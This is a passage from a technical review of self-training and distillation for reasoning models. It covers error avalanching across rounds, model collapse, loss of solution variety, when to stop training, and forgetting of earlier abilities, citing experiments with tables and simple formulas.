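The same experiment measured how many invalid traces an answer check would accept. For the model trained on correct traces, 0.5% of correct answers came from invalid traces on problems with 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. An answer check therefore becomes less reliable as problems get longer, and self-training depends on it most for long problems. Also checking the form and arithmetic of each step would have caught only about half of the invalid traces at 23 operations. In the rest, the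 arithmetic was correct but at least one step used the wrong quantities.

Faulty reasoning probably reaches the correct answer by luck more often in these problems than in ordinary mathematics. The arithmetic is modulo 23, so there are only 23 possible answers, and two different quantities often have the same value. Multiplying by zero also hides any earlier mistake in the other factor.

What the student already knows may explain much of the disagreement. Li and colleagues' model could do arithmetic before fine-tuning and mainly had to learn how to organize a long solution, so wrong digits in the traces had little effect on it. Yu and colleagues' models and the small models in the word-problem experiment had to learn the steps themselves from the traces. That difference doesn't explain the result in *Beyond Semantics*, where the models also started from scratch. None of these experiments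 makes the comparison in dispute, between a student trained on traces with right answers but wrong steps and one trained on fully correct traces of the same longer problems.

There is better evidence that missing steps do harm. Lù and Reddy also trained students on shortened versions of their traces, in which the passages of reasoning averaged about 1,000 characters.

| Reasoning in the training data | Tasks completed |
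|---|---|
| Complete | 41.5% |
| Removed | 33.6% |
| Cut off after 500 characters | 31.0% |
| Cut off after 250 characters | 26.8% |

The student completed 31.0% of the tasks before any fine-tuning, so training on reasoning cut off after 250 characters left it worse than no training, possibly because it learned to stop in the middle of a thought. In the mathematics experiment, training on traces with deleted steps also left the model worse than before. Length filters are aimed at this kind of damage. The difference between removing the reasoning and cutting it at 500 characters is too small to mean much.

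Complete traces with correct answers can also differ in how useful they are for training. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, collected traces from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, for the same roughly 500,000 mathematics problems, and kept only those with correct answers. All four of the student models they tested did better with the gpt-oss traces, three of them by about 5 percentage points and the fourth by 21. The DeepSeek traces kept branching into alternative ideas without following them far, and the students learned to do the same. Checking answers does not prevent this. Removing the traces that branched most often raised accuracy by an average of 3.6 points.

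## How do errors build up from one round to the next?

In self-training, each model learns the mistakes in the previous model's traces and adds some of its own. If mistakes multiply faster than training and filtering remove them, the error rate climbs until the model fails. Zhang and Parkes called this error avalanching and connected it with earlier self-training attempts that had stalled within a few rounds.

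A simple formula shows how an error avalanche can happen. If $e_r$ is the share of wrong traces in round $r$, let

$$e_{r+1} = a\,e_r + d .$$

Here $d$ is the share of fresh errors, which the model would make on slightly longer problems even after training on perfect data. The factor $a$ is the number of errors in the next round that each current error causes. Suppose $d$ is 0.1% and the original data has no errors:

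| Round | $a = 0.5$ | $a = 1$ | $a = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.19% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 0.20% | 1.0% | 11% |
| 15 | 0.20% | 1.5% | 87% |
| 16 | 0.20% | 1.6% | over 100% |

With $a = 0.5$, the error rate levels off at $d/(1-a)$, or 0.2%. With $a = 1.5$, the formula gives an error rate above 100% in round 16, so it must stop being accurate before then. The formula is only an illustration and isn't fitted to real training runs, and $a$ probably changes as errors become more common. But it shows why a failing loop can seem to work for several rounds. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, for example, addition models trained on unfiltered labels improved at first and then got worse.

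Filtering the traces lowers both $a$ and $d$. When errors are rare, a filter that multiplies the ratio of right traces to wrong ones by ten divides both by about ten. This reduces an $a$ of 1.5 to about 0.15, which prevents an avalanche of errors.

### Adding errors on purpose

For reverse addition, Lee and colleagues compared the accuracy of each generated dataset with the next model's accuracy on sums one digit longer. The second number was usually lower. This doesn't prove that errors were multiplying, because longer sums would be somewhat harder even after training on perfect data. To test the effect of errors directly, they added four kinds to the training data:

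| Kind of error | Change to the answer |
|---|---|
| Uniform | A random number of the same length replaces it |
| Perturb | The last three digits change at random by one |
| Drop digits | One, two or three of the last three digits disappear |
| Drop and perturb | Both of the previous changes |

The last three kinds imitate the model's own mistakes, which cluster near the end of the answer, where reverse addition puts the leading digits. Lee and colleagues added errors after round 5 in some runs and after round 20 in others, then continued for five more rounds. Accuracy crashed only when errors exceeded a certain share of the data. In the formula, $a$ seems to be below 1 when errors are rare and above 1 when they are common.

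Models could tolerate more errors at round 20 than at round 5. They may have learned the rule more firmly by then, but the way the training data is sampled could also contribute. Once a faulty dataset is no longer the newest, it shares half of the training with all the other old datasets, so its share is smaller after 20 rounds, when there are more of them.

In a separate test, a model still did well when random numbers replaced 80% of the answers to its newest sums. The right digit was still the most common one, as in the earlier experiment with random digits in mathematics traces. The model's own mistakes are less random, and models trained on self-generated answers did worse than models trained on partly random answers of similar accuracy.

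Lee and colleagues also checked whether later rounds correct old mistakes. They tested later models on the 19-digit sums that an earlier model had got wrong. Accuracy on these sums fell as training went on, so the models were memorizing the mistakes. They still often solved longer sums, apparently because they learned the wrong answers as exceptions and applied the general rule elsewhere.

More generated data can make a weak model worse. Lee and colleagues trained ten models on sums of up to ten digits, then had each write between 10,000 and a million answers to 11-digit sums. They kept the total amount of training on these answers the same by repeating the smaller datasets more often. Larger datasets led to lower accuracy at both 11 and 12 digits for models that got less than 98% of 11-digit sums right, but there was no clear trend for the better models. A model with 95% accuracy produces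 about 500 wrong answers in the smallest dataset and 50,000 in the largest. It can memorize 500 errors as exceptions, but it may learn 50,000 different ones as part of the general pattern.

### Model collapse and keeping old data

Error avalanches are related to model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models get steadily worse. Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse in *Nature* in 2024. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they distinguished early collapse, when a model loses the rare cases in the original data, from late collapse, when its output narrows until it no longer reflects that data.

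Many early experiments replaced the old data with newly generated data in every round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding the new data to the old. They trained small language models on children's stories, had each model write as many stories as the original set contained, and trained the next model from scratch. The models got worse at predicting stories from the original source when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed as good or improved when the stories accumulated. Generating more stories without keeping the originals slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

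For a simple linear model, the difference can be calculated exactly. If the first model has test error $E_1$, then after $n$ rounds

$$E_{\text{replace}} = nE_1, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = E_1\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \le \frac{\pi^2}{6}E_1 .$$

After 50 rounds, the error is 50 times $E_1$ if new data replaces the old, but only about 1.63 times $E_1$ if new data is added to the old. When data accumulates, the $i$-th dataset makes up $1/i$ of the total when it is added, so its noise contributes $1/i^2$ as much to the squared error as the first dataset's noise.

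Lee and colleagues' loop also accumulates data, but this guarantee doesn't apply to it. In the linear model, every round uses the same inputs, so the data always includes the original answers to them. When problems get longer each round, the original data has no answers at the new lengths. Training on it again can help preserve the general rule, but it can't correct a wrong answer to a 40-digit sum. The proof also assumes that errors average out to zero, but a model that keeps dropping digits makes the same kind of error every time.

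Researchers disagree about how much real data is needed to prevent collapse, partly because they define collapse differently. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. *Position* (2025), a paper on the meaning of model collapse, points out that when data accumulates, the share of real data can fall towards zero without the error growing indefinitely. Both can be true because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied.

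### What filters can and can't prevent

Filtering a model's output with a verifier can make the model improve over the rounds instead of getting worse, because the verifier adds information that the output lacks. But Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that repeatedly filtering and retraining pulls a linear model towards the verifier's estimate, even if that estimate is wrong.

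Suppose the true value is 10, the model's first estimate is 9, and the verifier's estimate is 11. If each round halves the gap between the two estimates, the model's estimates are 9, 10, 10.5 and 10.75. The error falls from 1 to 0 after one round, then grows to 0.75 by the third.

Yi and colleagues also tested an image model that started with 500 real handwritten digits. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real digits, the model improved quickly, then levelled off a little below the performance of a model trained directly on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, it levelled off early or got worse.

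Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) found in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* that none of their filters prevented four small, older code models from declining. They fine-tuned each model for five rounds, each time on 5,000 programs it had written. The table shows the share of HumanEval+ programming problems each model solved with the better-performing filter of each type.

| Model | At the start | No filter | Fixed rule | Model's own score |
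|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

The fixed rules checked that a program compiled, or that it was long enough and not too repetitive. None of the filters tested whether a program solved its problem.

In the clearest failure, a model's scores for its own programs rose while its performance fell. Song and colleagues prove that filtering by a model's scores has no effect if the model gives the same score to everything it is likely to write. They conclude that stable self-training needs outside verification. That may be right, but three of the four models in the table did better with their own scores than with a fixed rule. The experiment shows that checking a program's form isn't enough, but it didn't include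 an outside check of correctness.

Initial accuracy probably matters too. These models got most problems wrong from the beginning, whereas Lee and colleagues' models could already solve nearly all sums slightly longer than those they had trained on.

### Losing variety when the answers are right

Even if every trace is correct, a model can solve problems in fewer ways with each round. Suppose it uses one correct method 55% of the time and another 45%. If each round keeps only the most likely solution, the next model trains only on the first method.

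Sampling traces at random preserves both methods for longer, but rare methods can still disappear by chance. If a method appears in 1% of traces, there is a 37% chance that a round's sample of 100 won't include it. Later models then have no examples to relearn it from.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, argue that training on correct traces, as STaR does, actively favours the more common method. In their mathematical model, the probabilities $p_a$ and $p_b$ of two correct solutions change according to

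$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_a}{p_b} = \frac{p_a-p_b}{\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the total probability of correct solutions. Any lead therefore keeps growing until one solution takes over. This depends on how they model training, however. A model that exactly matched its filtered data would on average keep the two solutions in the same proportion, because both pass the filter equally often.

Loss of variety hardly matters in reverse addition, where each problem has only one right output. In ordinary mathematics it could prevent further progress, because a longer problem may require a method that the model no longer uses.

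One way to measure variety is pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems half the time. Its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@10 is 99.9%. If it always solves 70 of the problems after training and never solves the other 30, pass@1 rises to 70% but pass@10 falls to 70%.

*Mind the Gap* (2024), which identified the generation-verification gap as a limit on self-training, studied a seven-billion-parameter model trained on solutions to school mathematics problems that the model had judged correct. Over several rounds, pass@$k$ rose for small $k$ and fell for large $k$.

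The variety of traces can also fall during a single round of fine-tuning. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) sampled 100 traces per problem from Gemma-2-2B at different stages of fine-tuning. With more training, the traces contained fewer different answers and fewer different sequences of calculations, and became more similar in meaning. Some narrowing happens because the model is right more often. But *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), which fine-tuned a model to play games, found more narrowing than the gain in accuracy could explain.

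Not every study finds a loss of variety. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning and found that pass@$k$ generally rose along with pass@1. But it tested only up to ten attempts, which may be too few to reveal the loss of rare solutions. At least one of the starting models had already been distilled on reasoning traces, so it may have lost variety before reinforcement learning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that one line of models trained for reasoning had reached its lowest level of variety before reinforcement learning began.

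When models write their own practice problems, those can become repetitive too. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) sorted the problems from one such method, R-Zero, by type of mathematics. The five largest groups made up 17% of the problems in the first round and 69% in the fifth. A method that discouraged repetition kept the share to 24% and performed better. When repetition was discouraged more strongly, performance fell, perhaps because harder versions of familiar problems were excluded.

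*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that including several solution methods for the same problem largely preserved variety, whereas using different methods for different problems did not.

### When to stop

Testing each new model on problems of the newest length with known answers is the most reliable way to know when to stop. A few hundred problems can be enough, and they don't have to enter the training data. A model with a 1% error rate would get 300 out of 300 right only about 5% of the time, so a perfect score suggests that the true error rate is below 1%. In the earlier example with $a = 1.5$, stopping once errors exceed 1% would end training at round 5, well before the collapse. Returning to an earlier model is then safer than continuing to train, since later rounds can reinforce old mistakes.

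It also helps to count the problems a model has gained and lost since the start, because average accuracy can hide losses. *Phantom Gains* (2026) did this for a model that trained on its own majority-vote answers:

| Round | Accuracy | Problems gained | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 58.6% | 57 | 33 |
| 2 | 60.5% | 119 | 59 |
| 3 | 59.0% | 145 | 88 |

In the third round, the number of problems gained rose by 26 and the number lost rose by 29. A developer could stop when losses start to grow faster than gains, although small differences may be due to chance.

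Another sign is that the filter no longer improves the data. In *Mind the Gap*, the accuracy gained by filtering fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of the model's size. Lee and colleagues' models kept improving for dozens of rounds as the problems got longer, so this isn't a general limit on the number of rounds. Measuring the gain requires correct answers to some of the problems. The share of traces that pass the filter is easier to measure, but Song and colleagues' experiment shows that a model can accept more of its own traces as it gets worse.

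Researchers can monitor the variety of a model's outputs without knowing the correct answers. *Search-E1* (2026) uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about each next token, to choose which version of a model should start the next round. In its tests, entropy closely tracked three more direct measures of variety. But entropy can't replace a test with known answers, because a model with low entropy can still give wrong answers. On tasks with only one right output, low entropy may also just mean the model has learned the task.

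## What does the model lose of what it could do before?

Fine-tuning on longer traces can make a model less accurate on the short problems it started with, make it fail individual problems it used to solve, or weaken unrelated abilities such as following instructions and writing stories. Each loss needs its own test. For a model trained on addition, average accuracy on short sums can stay the same even if the model now fails some sums it used to solve, and testing addition doesn't measure whether the model has become worse at writing.

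### Why fine-tuning causes forgetting

A model uses the same parameters for everything it does, and fine-tuning adjusts them to reduce the loss on the new examples alone. If a change helps with the new examples and harms an old ability, nothing in that loss counts against it. For one small update with learning rate $\eta$, the loss on old examples changes by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}},$$

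where $g_{\text{old}}$ and $g_{\text{new}}$ are the gradients, the directions in which each loss rises fastest. If they roughly agree, learning the new examples also helps with the old ones. If they conflict, the product is negative and the old loss rises.

If replayed old examples make up a share $r$ of the training data, the change becomes

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\left[\, r\,|g_{\text{old}}|^2 + (1-r)\, g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}} \right].$$

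Suppose $|g_{\text{old}}|^2$ is 1 and the dot product of the old and new gradients is −0.2. The old loss then falls if replay makes up more than about 17% of training, and rises if it makes up less. In practice, this threshold keeps changing during training. While the model still handles the old examples perfectly, $g_{\text{old}}$ is close to zero and replay does almost nothing. Once training on the new examples damages an old ability, $g_{\text{old}}$ grows and replay counteracts the damage.

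Accuracy on short problems of the same task should be the easiest to protect, because a 6-digit sum and a 28-digit sum follow the same rule and their gradients mostly point in similar directions. SECToR's final model was still accurate on short sums after 22 rounds of training, with short sums kept in the training mixture throughout. A model trained only on long traces may still learn to write long ones for short problems. Unrelated abilities are harder to protect, because replayed sums train only addition. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* that the old data may also be unavailable. People who fine-tune a downloaded language model usually lack most of its original training text.

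### The missing test in RELAY

Yu and colleagues write that merging the original examples with the looped model's traces lets the student "retain its original reasoning capabilities". Their results can't confirm this because they didn't test the fine-tuned student on problems shorter than the old training limit. They also report no run without the original examples, so even if the student kept all its accuracy on short problems, we wouldn't know whether including those examples was the reason.

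The shortest problems are rarely replayed. In the original training set, the number of examples at each length is proportional to the length, so there are fifteen times as many arithmetic problems with 15 operators as with one. If the replayed examples are a random sample of that set, problems with up to three operators make up 5% of the replayed examples and about 2% of the whole arithmetic mixture.

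A proper test would take little compute with models this small. One could fine-tune copies of the same student on mixtures with 0%, 5%, 20% and 40% old examples, then test every length from one operator to 25. Each copy would need the same number of updates on generated traces, because otherwise copies with more old examples would also get less practice on long problems. A copy that continued training on only the original data would show how much the scores change without new traces. Because the student performs three tasks, one could also leave edit distance out of the mixture and test whether the model can still do it.

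### Losses behind a rising average

In the August 2026 audit *Phantom Gains*, the majority-vote model gained 145 problems and lost 88. The audit also covered STaR, which keeps traces with correct answers, and distillation from a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b. Each student started as Qwen3-8B and trained for three rounds of 256 problems. The main test had 1,163 mathematics problems near the limit of the original model's ability, where changes are easiest to see.

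STaR raised average accuracy on 1,163 problems by 5.6 points, but the model failed 106 problems it had solved before. The average doesn't show these losses, because gaining 171 problems and losing 106 raises it as much as gaining 65 and losing none. The losses occurred even though STaR used the true answers to filter the generated traces.

Some apparent losses are noise. The researchers tested the untrained model twice on 200 other problems, with one answer per problem and no deliberate randomness. The second time, it failed nine problems it had solved the first time and solved six it had failed, mainly because the server processes requests in batches. The researchers therefore had each model answer every problem 128 times. They count a problem as solved if at least 59% of the answers are right and as unsolved if fewer than 41% are. In between, the problem keeps its previous status.

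The method reports some gains and losses even without training. With as many repeat tests as the trained models had, the untrained model gained a median of 10 problems and lost 8. Losses under majority-vote training and STaR were 11 and 13 times as large. In more than half of these losses, the share of correct answers fell by over 23 points, more than it ever changed in the untrained model. These counts don't measure how often the models forget ordinary problems, because the test set was built to make changes visible.

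The loss count for distillation is unusable. The student picked up its teacher's wordy style, and the share of its answers that hit the token limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. An answer cut off before its conclusion counts as wrong, so distillation, the most effective method, appeared to cause the most loss. Training on longer traces could easily cause the same problem elsewhere, because a model that only writes longer answers can appear to have lost abilities when tested under an old token limit.

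The study also counted improvements on 60 competition problems. Several entries in a cell are separate training runs.

| Training | Lost, of 1,163 | Improved, of 60 | Improved, of the 22 the original almost never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| STaR | 106 | 11 | 2 |
| Majority vote | 88 | 19, 4, 4 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Distillation | No usable count | 36, 37, 33 | 10, 11, 8 |

Self-training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time. On the ten problems that the original model never solved in 1,408 attempts, the difference between distillation and majority vote could be due to chance.

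Results also varied between runs. On a set of 175 problems, three majority-vote runs lost 0.55, 1.53 and 1.33 problems for each one gained, so two of the three lost more than they gained. Three STaR runs lost 0.70, 0.74 and 0.45. None of these experiments lengthened the problems from round to round, so they don't show how many problems a model would lose while learning to solve longer ones.

### Why a model's own fresh traces may do less harm

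Text sampled from a model in its current state is called on-policy data. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that training on it causes less forgetting because it changes the model less. They measure the change by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} .$$

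Suppose the original model $\pi_0$ solves a problem by method A 60% of the time and by method B 20% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 20%. If it trains on its own correct traces, it moves towards 75% A and 25% B, and the divergence is 0.22. If it trains on a dataset that always uses B, it moves towards 100% B, and the divergence is 1.61. Either way the model becomes perfectly accurate, but training on the all-B dataset moves it seven times as far. The paper includes a proof that keeping the correct answers in their existing proportions is the smallest change, by this measure, that makes a model always right.

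The experiments compared fine-tuning on fixed answers with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that has the model write several answers to each problem and makes the better ones more likely. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, under dozens of settings. GRPO left the model's scores on unrelated tests nearly unchanged, while fine-tuning lowered them as the new skill improved.

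For a closer look, the researchers used a small network that recognized handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as the answer for an even image, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. KL divergence on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the best measure of how far the parameters had moved explained 58%. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71%. (These figures use the divergence with the original model's probabilities as the weights, the reverse of the formula above. In the small network, the formula above did almost as well, at 93%.)

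In one comparison relevant to self-training, a model that kept sampling new answers and trained only on the correct ones behaved much like a model trained with GRPO, which also makes wrong answers less likely. So the benefit came from training on the model's own newly sampled answers. STaR instead stores a batch of traces for each round. The current model generates these traces at the start of the round, but they match it less closely after each update.

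But training on stored traces doesn't always cause much forgetting. In the same paper, fine-tuning on text from a model already trained with reinforcement learning gave the same balance of learning and forgetting as the reinforcement learning. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found reduced forgetting with such traces. Across their models and tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, and a larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting.

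The argument is weaker for the exact tasks that dominate research on length, because it relies on there being several correct outputs, some closer than others to what the model already tends to produce. In reverse addition, each sum has only one correct output, so correct training data trains the model toward the same outputs regardless of who or what generated it.

### Self-distillation with a demonstration

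On-policy training normally needs a way to score the model's answers. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, replace the score with a demonstration of a good answer. Their method, Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), appeared in January 2026 and works like this:

1. The student gets a question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher, which is the same model or a running average of its recent versions, gets the question together with the demonstration. At each point in the student's answer, it gives probabilities for the next token.
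3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The student thus gets corrections to its own text, in a similar style. On a tool-use task, the original seven-billion-parameter model solved 42% of the problems without demonstrations and all of them when given the right ones. The model given demonstrations had a divergence from the original of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned directly on the demonstrations.

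When one model learned three skills in turn, SDFT largely preserved the earlier ones, while with ordinary fine-tuning the model lost each skill as it learned the next. SDFT also better preserved long reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning on medical questions whose answers included no chain of thought shortened Olmo-3-7B-Think's average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. With SDFT, responses averaged 4,180 tokens and accuracy rose to 43.7%.

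Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use feedback on the student's attempt, such as an error message from a program, or a correct solution the student found on another try. They compared their method, SDPO, with fine-tuning on stored successful outputs of the same kind of self-teacher:

| Training | Programming | Average of four old tests | Creative writing (one of the four) |
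|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 43.5 | 13.7 |
| Fine-tuning on stored outputs | 42.7 | 41.4 | 8.9 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 41.8 | 10.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 42.4 | 11.1 |

The model fine-tuned on stored outputs learned less than the one trained with SDPO and forgot about twice as much. The paper says that on-policy methods "do not suffer from catastrophic forgetting", which is somewhat overstated, since the SDPO model's creative-writing score still fell by 19%. Besides using fresh outputs, SDPO had a teacher that improved during training and supplied probabilities for many possible tokens at each position, whereas the stored outputs came from the initial teacher.

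### Fresh traces are not enough

Wang, Zhao and colleagues reported in *Denser ≠ Better* (July 2026) that a model trained on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, one after another, lost more of its earlier abilities with SDPO than with GRPO. With a fixed teacher for each stage, SDPO raised accuracy on competition mathematics from 33% to 56%, but it had fallen back to 34% by the end of the sequence. Accuracy on tool use started at 49% and ended at 10%. When the teacher was updated more quickly to follow the student, the model collapsed during the third stage. The model trained with GRPO learned more slowly but ended above the original model in every category.

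Their explanation is that fresh samples determine where the student gets corrections, while the teacher determines what they are. In the earlier example, a teacher with a demonstration of method B will favour B even when the student is using A correctly. Let $P_0$ be the original model, $P_B$ the model that the teacher's corrections lead to, and $Q$ the closest model to $P_0$ with the same success rate as $P_B$. They prove that

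$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_B \,\|\, P_0) - D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P_0) = \mathbb{E}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}(b_t \,\|\, q_t) \ge 0,$$

where $b_t$ and $q_t$ are the next-token probabilities of $P_B$ and $Q$ at each point in text written by $P_B$. Every unnecessary preference of the teacher therefore adds to the distance. Whether the distance causes forgetting is a separate question, for which they rely on the relationship in *RL's Razor*.

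*OPDArena*, a benchmark from October 2026 by Xu, Ye and colleagues, separates the two influences more cleanly. Students learned mathematics from their own fresh traces in every case, but their teachers had different training. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy changed by this many percentage points:

| Training | Mathematics | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on stored solutions | +16.0 | −2.8 |
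| Reinforcement learning | +14.1 | +0.8 |
| Own traces, with the fine-tuned model as teacher | +13.0 | −4.1 |
| Own traces, with the reinforcement-learning model as teacher | +14.2 | +0.8 |

The student of the fine-tuned teacher forgot more than its teacher had. In the three other models in the main results, students of fine-tuned teachers forgot less than their teachers but more than students of teachers trained with reinforcement learning.

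The benchmark also tested whether changes in the model's predictions on the new task alone can predict forgetting, as *RL's Razor* proposes. Changes on unrelated tasks were a more consistent guide. This isn't surprising, because the researchers measured forgetting on those tasks, but it means that a small change on long sums is weak evidence that the model's other abilities are intact.

SDFT has had mixed results outside its original paper. Zhu and colleagues trained four models on tool use and tested five abilities they already had. The table shows the change in tool use, then the average change in the older abilities, both in percentage points.

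| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | SDFT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | +26.8, −4.7 | +21.7, −2.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | +26.8, −5.0 | +24.8, −1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +13.4, −2.0 | −17.5, 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | +7.2, −2.8 | +8.3, −4.5 |

SDFT caused less forgetting in three models, but one of them, Llama, also failed to learn the task. Zhu and colleagues suggest that SDFT works best where the model already has some ability. Their own method uses a similar teacher but trains on the fixed demonstration text instead of fresh samples. It caused slightly less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning in all four models on this task, so part of the benefit of self-distillation seems to come from learning the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of a single correct token.

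### Hints that discourage second thoughts

The amount of information in the teacher's hint can also affect what the model forgets. Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, treat reasoning as a path through a network, with many easy steps and a few crucial ones. Training on complete correct paths changes the model's preferences at every step, including easy ones that other tasks use differently. A hint that lists only the crucial steps changes the preferences only at those steps. They prove that self-distillation with such hints can learn new tasks and keep the old ones, whereas fine-tuning can overwrite them. But they assume that tasks conflict only in the easy steps, where the hints don't change the model's preferences. The theory describes one way forgetting could happen, but not how often real tasks meet that condition.

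Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five models that reason at length before answering, using a teacher that was given hints. When the hints were full solutions, accuracy on competition mathematics fell in all five models, by 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points. The models did as well as before or better when their output was limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but at limits of 32,000 or more they lost the advantage that long reasoning had given them.

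Training on only the first 4,096 tokens of each response does not seem to explain this loss by itself. Under the same limit, a 1.7-billion-parameter student improved from 37.2% to 39.2% when its larger teacher had no solutions, but fell to 35.0% when that teacher received them. A teacher that has the solution gives less support to words like "wait" and "maybe", which often begin a correction. The students wrote fewer of these words, even after accounting for their shorter responses. Hints that contained only the final answer did less harm than full solutions.

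The model learns to go straight to the answer and loses some of its ability to recover from a mistake. This may be the most awkward kind of forgetting for anyone trying to extend a chain of thought, because recovery matters most on long problems.

### Which precautions have evidence

Replay has a clear rationale, but none of these experiments establishes how much of it a model needs when training on longer traces. A developer without the old data can use the original model to provide a substitute. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues tested a version of this by training the fine-tuned model on general prompts with the original model as the teacher. This restored some of the lost abilities, but not all.

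There is more direct evidence that reducing the size of an update limits forgetting. Wang and colleagues took a model that SDPO had trained on mathematics and moved its parameters halfway back to their original values, keeping only the largest components of the change. Accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 56% to 50%, still well above the original 33%, while accuracy on logic puzzles recovered from 75% to 79%, close to the original 82%. Across different training methods, however, the distance that parameters move is a poor predictor of forgetting. Restricting which parameters can change does not reliably prevent forgetting either. *Phantom Gains* trained only a small set of added parameters and still found large losses.

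Fresh samples usually help when they come with a suitable teacher or a reliable score, but they slow training. SDFT took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. It was also hard to use SDFT to turn a model that answers directly into one that writes out its reasoning. Keeping a model close to its existing habits protects old abilities, but may make it harder to train the model to write much longer traces. A compromise is to generate new traces more often and make fewer updates on each batch, though none of these studies tested that on progressively longer problems.

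Testing old abilities is worthwhile whichever method a developer uses. The tests should cover every shorter length and include subjects closely related to the new one as well as distant ones. Wang and colleagues found the largest losses on tasks at a middle distance from the training data, such as difficult science questions after training on mathematics. The token limit must be high enough for the model to finish long reasoning. Small tests can also mislead. In *Phantom Gains*, the model's rate of refusing harmful requests appeared to fall by 10 points after self-training when measured on ten prompts, but the effect disappeared with fifty.

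## Does the method work on large language models and natural problems?

On natural mathematics, code and puzzles, training a large language model on its own correct traces mostly makes it more reliable at problems it could already solve some of the time. The best evidence of success on longer problems comes from reinforcement learning on short problems chained into long ones with known answers.

### What makes a natural problem longer?

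The length of an addition problem can be measured in digits, but there is no agreed way to measure the length of a natural problem, such as an exam question or a bug in a program. Possible measures include the number of steps in the solution, the number of tokens a model writes, the time a person needs and how often models fail, but these can rank the same problems differently.

In natural problems, steps are the closest equivalent of digits. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explicit-horizon tasks, which have a known number of dependent parts, from implicit-horizon tasks, which take several dependent but unmarked steps. Most natural problems have an implicit horizon, so one person could split a proof into six steps and another could split the same proof into twenty.

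Tokens are easy to count, but their number depends on the model's style. *Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li et al., 2026) found that a reasoning model wrote five to eight times as many tokens as an ordinary model of the same size, even when both were right. If problem length is measured in tokens, a model could seem to handle longer problems just by becoming wordier.

METR uses the time a task takes people, which doesn't depend on the model. But this time is expensive to measure, and it can be long because a task involves a lot of reading or typing, even if it involves little reasoning.

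Failure rate is easy to measure when the answers are known, but it mixes length with other kinds of difficulty. A one-step question about a rare disease may defeat a model that can add 50-digit numbers. Still, the failure rate determines whether a teacher can supply any traces at all. If the teacher solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance of at least one correct trace in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$:

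| Teacher's success rate | 0% | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one correct trace in 4 attempts | 0% | 4% | 19% | 59% | 94% |
| At least one correct trace in 10 attempts | 0% | 10% | 40% | 89% | 99.9% |

When the answers are known, a teacher can supply correct traces for problems it usually fails, given enough attempts, and the student may learn to solve those problems reliably. The student gets no traces for problems the teacher never solves.

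### STaR and ReST-EM

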